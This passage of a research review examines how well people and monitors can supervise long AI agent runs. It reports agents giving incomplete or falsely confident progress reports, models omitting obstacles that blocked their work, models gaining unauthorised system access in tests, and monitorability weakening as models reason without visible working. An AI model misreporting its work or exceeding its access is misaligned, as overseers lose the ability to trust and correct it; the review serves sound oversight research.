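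The researchers also gave the model examples to learn from. To make these, the same model had estimated the progress at each step of finished runs, with the outcome given. In a control condition, the examples contained random percentages and invented explanations.

| Condition | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Estimate before each action | 53.5% | 36.3% |
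| Estimate, with examples made in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Estimate, with random percentages in the examples | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Asking for progress estimates lowered success for both models. In one run, the model mistook an available colour for one already selected and estimated that it was 80% done. With the examples, it estimated 45% and described the colour correctly. A false report like this can make the agent skip a necessary step.

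The examples made in hindsight raised success above the original level, but only part of the gain came from their percentages. For GPT-5.1, they raised success by 4.5 points, while examples with random percentages raised it by 2.5. The examples with random percentages still contained real shopping runs, which may have helped the model understand the task.

Results for smaller models also suggest that the content of the estimates mattered little. With estimates, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and fell from 14.1% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Ma and colleagues replaced the estimates with random numbers, the rates were almost the same, at 16.4% and 10.2%. The extra text and the changed prompt may therefore explain much of the effect.

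When the researchers trained models on WebShop with reinforcement learning, those that gave progress estimates usually did at least as well as those trained by standard methods without them. Adding a step in which the model reassessed each finished run raised the average success rate by another 6 to 12 points. The harm from prompting for estimates in the first test may therefore apply mainly to models that haven't been trained to make them.

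The percentages from the baseline models, which had no training in reassessing their estimates, were almost useless to a supervisor. Their average estimate was at most 1.9 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, and for Qwen2.5-7B there was no difference. After training with hindsight, the gap grew to between 6 and 32 points. But the trained models made those estimates after the run, when the outcome was already available to them, so the comparison doesn't show that a percentage reported during the work would warn a supervisor of failure.

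### What readers learn from a coding agent's reports

A stage tag can be correct and still leave out a failed test or a risky workaround. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions with a method called CTXGAP. An agent using the model HY4-preview worked on 37 reported bugs in real software projects. It received four instructions in turn: investigate without changing the code, fix the bug, run tests and report the results, and assess the remaining risks. The researchers saved the full record after each instruction, which gave four checkpoints per task.

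A model then extracted facts, such as a failed attempt or a decision, from each record and wrote a question and a reference answer for each sampled fact. In a separate query, the same model answered the questions using only part of the record. A judge gave full credit for a correct answer and half for a partly correct one. The table shows the average scores on 4,799 questions.

| Material available to the reader | Average length in characters | Score |
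|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 24% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52% |
| Full terminal record | 25,477 | 74% |
| Full context, without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 93% |

The agent itself scored 94% when the researchers asked it the questions in a separate copy of the session. A supervisor could therefore get the information by asking the agent, but would have to know what to ask. In one case, the agent found that a change to Django, a framework for building websites, could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then used another device. Its reports didn't mention when this could happen, so a supervisor would have had little reason to ask about it.

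Reading the terminal record closes about half of the gap between reading the reports and reading the full context. The record is almost four times as long as the reports, however, and the readers were models that received all of it, so a person skimming it might learn much less.

The questions behind the 41-point gap came from the full record, which gives its readers an advantage, and many asked for details that a good report might leave out. The gap therefore does not mean that 41% of the important information was missing. Xu and colleagues had two models judge whether a supervisor could use each fact in a sample. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55% and readers of the full record scored 91%, which is still a large gap of 36 points. No human supervisors judged which facts were relevant.

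The result doesn't depend on one model or harness. On a smaller set of 12 tasks, the gap ranged from 39 to 49 points across three harnesses, and it was 53 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the coding. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced HY4-preview in every part of the measurement on the original 37 tasks, the gap was 40 points.

### Mentioned but insufficient

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports, and estimated how much of the gap came from each cause. Facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail accounted for 55% or 59% of the gap, depending on who judged them. Facts that the reports left out accounted for 42% or 34%, and facts that the reports explained well enough but the reader missed accounted for only 3% or 4%. These estimates are uncertain, and the share from too little detail could be below half.

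For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake version of psql, a database program. The agent had written two scripts, one to record the settings that the program received and one to test it with and without a password. The report did not identify or explain either script, so someone checking the fix would know that a test had been run but not what it covered. In the delivery lookup, "records checked" would have the same weakness. "Parcel P-08 belongs to customer C-114" would show the supervisor what the agent had compared.

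Mentioning more facts may not help. In a test on 99 facts that the reports had described too briefly, adding another mention made no measurable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points compared with adding a mention. The researchers could see the reference answers when they chose this evidence, and some of it used nearly the same words as the answers. Without the closest matches, the gain was 14 points.

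### Gaps after successful repairs and over time

The agent's report could be inadequate even when its repair succeeded. The agent fixed 30 of the 37 bugs, according to tests it had not seen. At the last checkpoint of these 30 tasks, readers of the reports scored 57% and readers of the full context scored 92%. Readers of the full context scored higher in 28 of the 30 tasks. By that checkpoint, the agent had already been explicitly told to assess the remaining risks.

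The number of facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports also rose during each task. The last column compares the reports with the agent's own answers.

| Checkpoint | Missing facts from the current stage | Missing facts from earlier stages | Total | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investigation | 9.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 43 points |
| 2. Repair | 11.5 | 7.5 | 19.0 | 47 points |
| 3. Testing | 3.1 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 44 points |
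| 4. Risk assessment | 3.4 | 18.9 | 22.3 | 36 points |

Most of the increase in omissions came between the first two checkpoints. After that, the agent added few new omissions, but its later reports rarely filled in the earlier ones. The score gap still shrank at the end because the questions also covered facts that the reports did explain. The total number of omissions can grow without each new report being worse than the last.

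A fact missing from a report may describe a problem the agent has already resolved. In one task, a test command failed after the agent had temporarily removed its changes. The agent then restored them and ran the test successfully, but its reports left out the failure. The omission might matter to someone investigating how the agent works, but perhaps not to someone deciding whether to accept the fix. Each checkpoint involved a different kind of work, so these results don't show the effect of a longer run alone.

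### Better reports at the same length

To test whether the reports were simply too short, Xu and colleagues had a model with the full record rewrite them at about the same total length. On 129 checkpoints, the original reports scored 67% and an ordinary rewrite scored 75%. A rewrite targeted at the kinds of fact that reports often omit scored 76%, not measurably better than the ordinary one. The original reports scored higher here than in the main results because the researchers selected checkpoints and averaged scores differently.

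The reports could therefore have included more useful information. However, the rewriter could look back over everything up to the checkpoint, while the agent wrote its reports one at a time, so an agent reporting as it works might not achieve the same gain.

Adding a summary to the existing reports gave different results. The researchers used one set of tasks to identify what the reports often left out, mainly facts, failures, progress and the state of the software environment. They then tested several kinds of summary on 30 other tasks.

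| Addition to the original reports | Score | Length compared with an ordinary summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | None |
| Ordinary summary of progress | 52% | 1 |
| Structured summary with fixed fields | 60% | 2.0 |
| Targeted summary | 69% | 3.6 |
| Targeted summary with a length limit | 56% | 0.9 |

An ordinary summary probably repeated much of what the reports already contained. Structured and targeted summaries added more, but they were much longer. When Xu and colleagues trimmed ordinary and targeted summaries to within 10% of each other's length, the targeted ones still helped more, but by only 2.4 points. Asking an agent for its failed attempts and the state of the environment can therefore add facts missing from its reports if it has enough space, while asking only for "a summary" may add little.

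It is less clear how much the missing facts would change a supervisor's decisions. A model playing the supervisor changed its next instruction in 72% of cases after receiving a fact missing from the reports, and in 53% after receiving one they already contained. Only one of seven instructions checked explicitly addressed the added fact, so much of the change may have been ordinary variation between outputs. The study also didn't test whether people would have supervised the work better with the missing facts.

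### Unmentioned obstacles

Newer models can still leave problems out of their reports, which could lead a user to mistake a partial result for a complete one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

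OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions are part of the harness, so developers who use the same models in a different harness may need to write their own and test whether they work.

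## Whether longer runs are harder to supervise

Agents' stage tags are often wrong while a task is under way, and the number of facts missing from a coding agent's reports rose at each checkpoint. A supervisor who needs more than the reports contain has to read the record of the run, approve actions as they happen, or have another model do these jobs. Longer runs could make this harder because there is more to read, an error could be in more places, people may have fewer chances to step in, and automated monitors may become less accurate. There is little research on the problem. When Chen and colleagues first sorted 1,419 papers on long tasks, only 10 fell into the category that includes oversight of long-running agents.

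### More material to read

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a run in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The main agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to 79 sub-agents, and its context was compacted eight times. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

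Reading the whole record would take a person about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Reading only the main agent's share would take about 70 hours but leave out most of the work.

A final grade is quick to read but gives little information about a long run. Pilditch and colleagues note that it leaves out abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test. If the delivery firm's agent returns the wrong extension, the error must be in one of eight steps, whereas a bad research paper could result from an error in any of thousands of actions.

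Parallel sub-agents make the record longer and harder to follow. If they share files, one sub-agent's mistake can first show up in another's work. Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators can repeat them only a few times. One or two runs aren't enough to tell whether an agent's behavior is typical or happened by chance.

Transect, a tool for reading such runs, places tool calls, compactions, token use and sub-agents on one timeline. Language models then divide the run into phases and label each one using categories that the evaluators define. Each label links to the part of the record it describes. In the research run, the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and on writing the paper, and showed little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily miss this.

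Transect classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. The labels could also change with a different judge model or set of categories. Agreement between several models would show that the labels are stable, but not that they are correct. An expert would have to check them against the underlying record, which is the work the labels were meant to save. The paper demonstrates Transect on one run, so it can't show whether reviewers who use it miss fewer errors.

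More runs also mean more records to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 records led to three incidents but left out a set of records that contained a fourth, so reading the selected records more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed simple signs of internet access. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

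### Locating the error

After learning that a run has failed, a supervisor has to find where it went wrong. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Annotators had marked the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the delivery lookup, this would be copying the shipment number as 7713. A "step" here is one entry in the record, such as a message or a tool result, so step counts are not chain lengths.

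In one of these runs, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. They retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, an agent made the decisive error of misreading the table and leaving out *Demon Slayer*. The failure became visible at step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, has a model link each step to the earlier results it uses. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through these links and chooses the most likely cause. If the record is long, DeFA splits it into segments and gives the model the full text of one segment at a time, with summaries of the others.

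With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 53% of all runs. Its accuracy fell from 46% in runs of 11 to 32 steps to 17% in runs of 33 to 130. It did better than seven other methods in every length band, and led the best of them by 12.5 percentage points in runs of 11 to 32 steps.

Part of this fall could occur because longer runs have more steps to choose from. The table's typical lengths for the two bands, 19 and 65 steps, are the bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

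| Measure | 11 to 32 steps | 33 to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a random guess | 5% | 1.5% |
| DeFA's accuracy | 46% | 17% |
| DeFA's accuracy compared with a random guess | 9 times | 11 times |
| Number of equally likely steps that would give DeFA's accuracy | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The share of the fall that chance explains depends on how the method fails. Suppose it either recognises the faulty step or guesses at random from the whole run. If it recognised errors equally often at both lengths, its accuracy would drop only from 46% to about 44%, because random guesses add little to its accuracy at either length. Chance would then explain about 2 points of the 29-point fall.

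If the method instead always narrows the search to the same fraction of the run and guesses within it, a run 3.5 times as long would leave 3.5 times as many candidates, and accuracy would fall from 46% to 13%. DeFA's 17% is slightly higher, so on this assumption the larger number of candidates explains the entire fall.

The real method probably lies between these two cases. Across runs of all lengths, its answer was within one step of the decisive error 57% of the time and within three steps 72% of the time, so it often found the right area but missed the exact step. A much simpler method, which gives the model the whole record at once, found the exact step in only 18% of runs but came within three steps in 68%. The two methods may be almost equally useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

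The supervisor has more work under either explanation, because an accuracy of 46% is like having about two plausible steps to check, and 17% is like having about six.

The size of the fall is uncertain. The 17.2% figure could come from as few as 29 long runs, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. Who&When also pools runs from two kinds of agent system, so long and short runs may differ in more than length. DeFA starts with runs already known to have failed, whereas a supervisor watching a run in progress has to notice that something is wrong before looking for the cause.

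### How often people step in

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) is based on millions of interactions with the company's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

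These figures are indirect evidence about run length because they compare tasks by complexity. Claude also made the classifications from single tool calls, without seeing the rest of the run. A customer's staff may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At the start of 2026, Claude typically worked unattended for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, but they became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

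New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The share of stretches of work that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. Claude Code also gives users a chance to supervise it by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help supervision only if they come at the right moments, which the study did not measure.

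Asking people for fewer approvals weakens supervision only if they use those approvals to catch mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

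A later experiment measured how often people miss a dangerous request. Anthropic used it to support the change announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the figures. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Approving the request did no damage.

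The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier would have stopped it in 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 commands that the testers let through and missed only 6 that they stopped. The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the most direct evidence that people miss more as a session gets longer, but length doesn't explain most of the misses, since the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. The drop in the share of dangerous commands they caught, from 17% to 5%, may partly reflect differences between testers, because those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest to approve them. If the number of requests causes the fatigue, a long run with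 few permission requests might not have the same effect.

People may examine larger decisions more closely. In the same report, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests, though this could also be because plans contain more to disagree with. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete it, because agents in real coding sessions left more than a quarter of their planned steps undone.

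Companies now deliberately remove some of this human checking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) describes a similar approach to finished code, in which the team looks for the least human review time that does not increase incidents or the number of changes that later have to be undone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps the whole program in mind, and that one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

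This target relies on reverts and incidents, which include only the errors that somebody notices. If reviewers understand less of the code, some errors may go unnoticed for longer, and the count could stay low for a while even as quality falls.

### How length affects automated monitors

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well others can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

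A longer run can make a monitor's task easier or harder, depending on what it is looking for. Suppose a monitor reviews each action separately and has a 20% chance of detecting an unwanted one. If the agent must take ten such actions to do any harm, the monitor has an 89% chance of detecting at least one. If a single action is enough, the chance stays at 20% however long the run is.

False alarms accumulate the same way as errors in a chain. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise an alarm in 8% of harmless runs with eight actions. In a run with 554 actions, like the main agent's in the research project, it will raise five or six false alarms on average. To keep false alarms to one in twenty runs of that length, it could flag only about one harmless action in 11,000. Its operator might have to make it less sensitive to achieve this, and it would then miss more real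 problems. These calculations assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent.

The few measurements by run length don't show that supervision generally gets worse in longer runs. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's success rate did not change with the length of the session. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted side tasks were generally easier to detect in longer runs, but those runs probably involved harder side tasks, so length may not be the cause. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer written reasoning is easier to monitor, and that monitoring only actions and final outputs works far less well. A run can have many actions and little visible reasoning, so this doesn't mean that every long run is easier to monitor.

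A monitor can miss errors even in a very short exchange if it isn't told what to check, so the choice of monitor and its instructions may matter more than the length of the run. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xin Xu (2026) tested nine models on short exchanges in which an assistant might have given a user someone else's data. In the easiest cases, the value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these without a false alarm, but the models averaged only 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. More capable models did not do clearly better. When Xu told some of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average accuracy rose from 59% to 84%.

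### Longer runs and newer models

Newer models are usually given longer tasks, so if newer models are harder to supervise, length may not be the reason. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models and concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

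One of these properties is how much a model has to write down to solve a problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports the institute's figures for mathematics problems. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These figures compare models and don't measure the effect of the number of steps in a run. A supervisor who relies on visible reasoning could learn less from a short run by GPT-6 Astra than from a long one by an older model.

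*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, examines what makes a model easier or harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Models that got better at predicting text during initial training could also solve more problems without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. These causes all act before a run begins, so dividing a task into shorter runs would not remove them.

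A company that gives a new model longer jobs might blame the length of the jobs for problems that come from the model. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the model, researchers would have to test one model on tasks of several lengths and several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same monitor and the same kinds of error in both comparisons.

Outside reviewers also have doubts about how well Anthropic monitors its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The three reviewers, who work at METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and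 examples in the unpublished version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. These doubts concern monitoring in general, so they apply to short runs as well as long ones.
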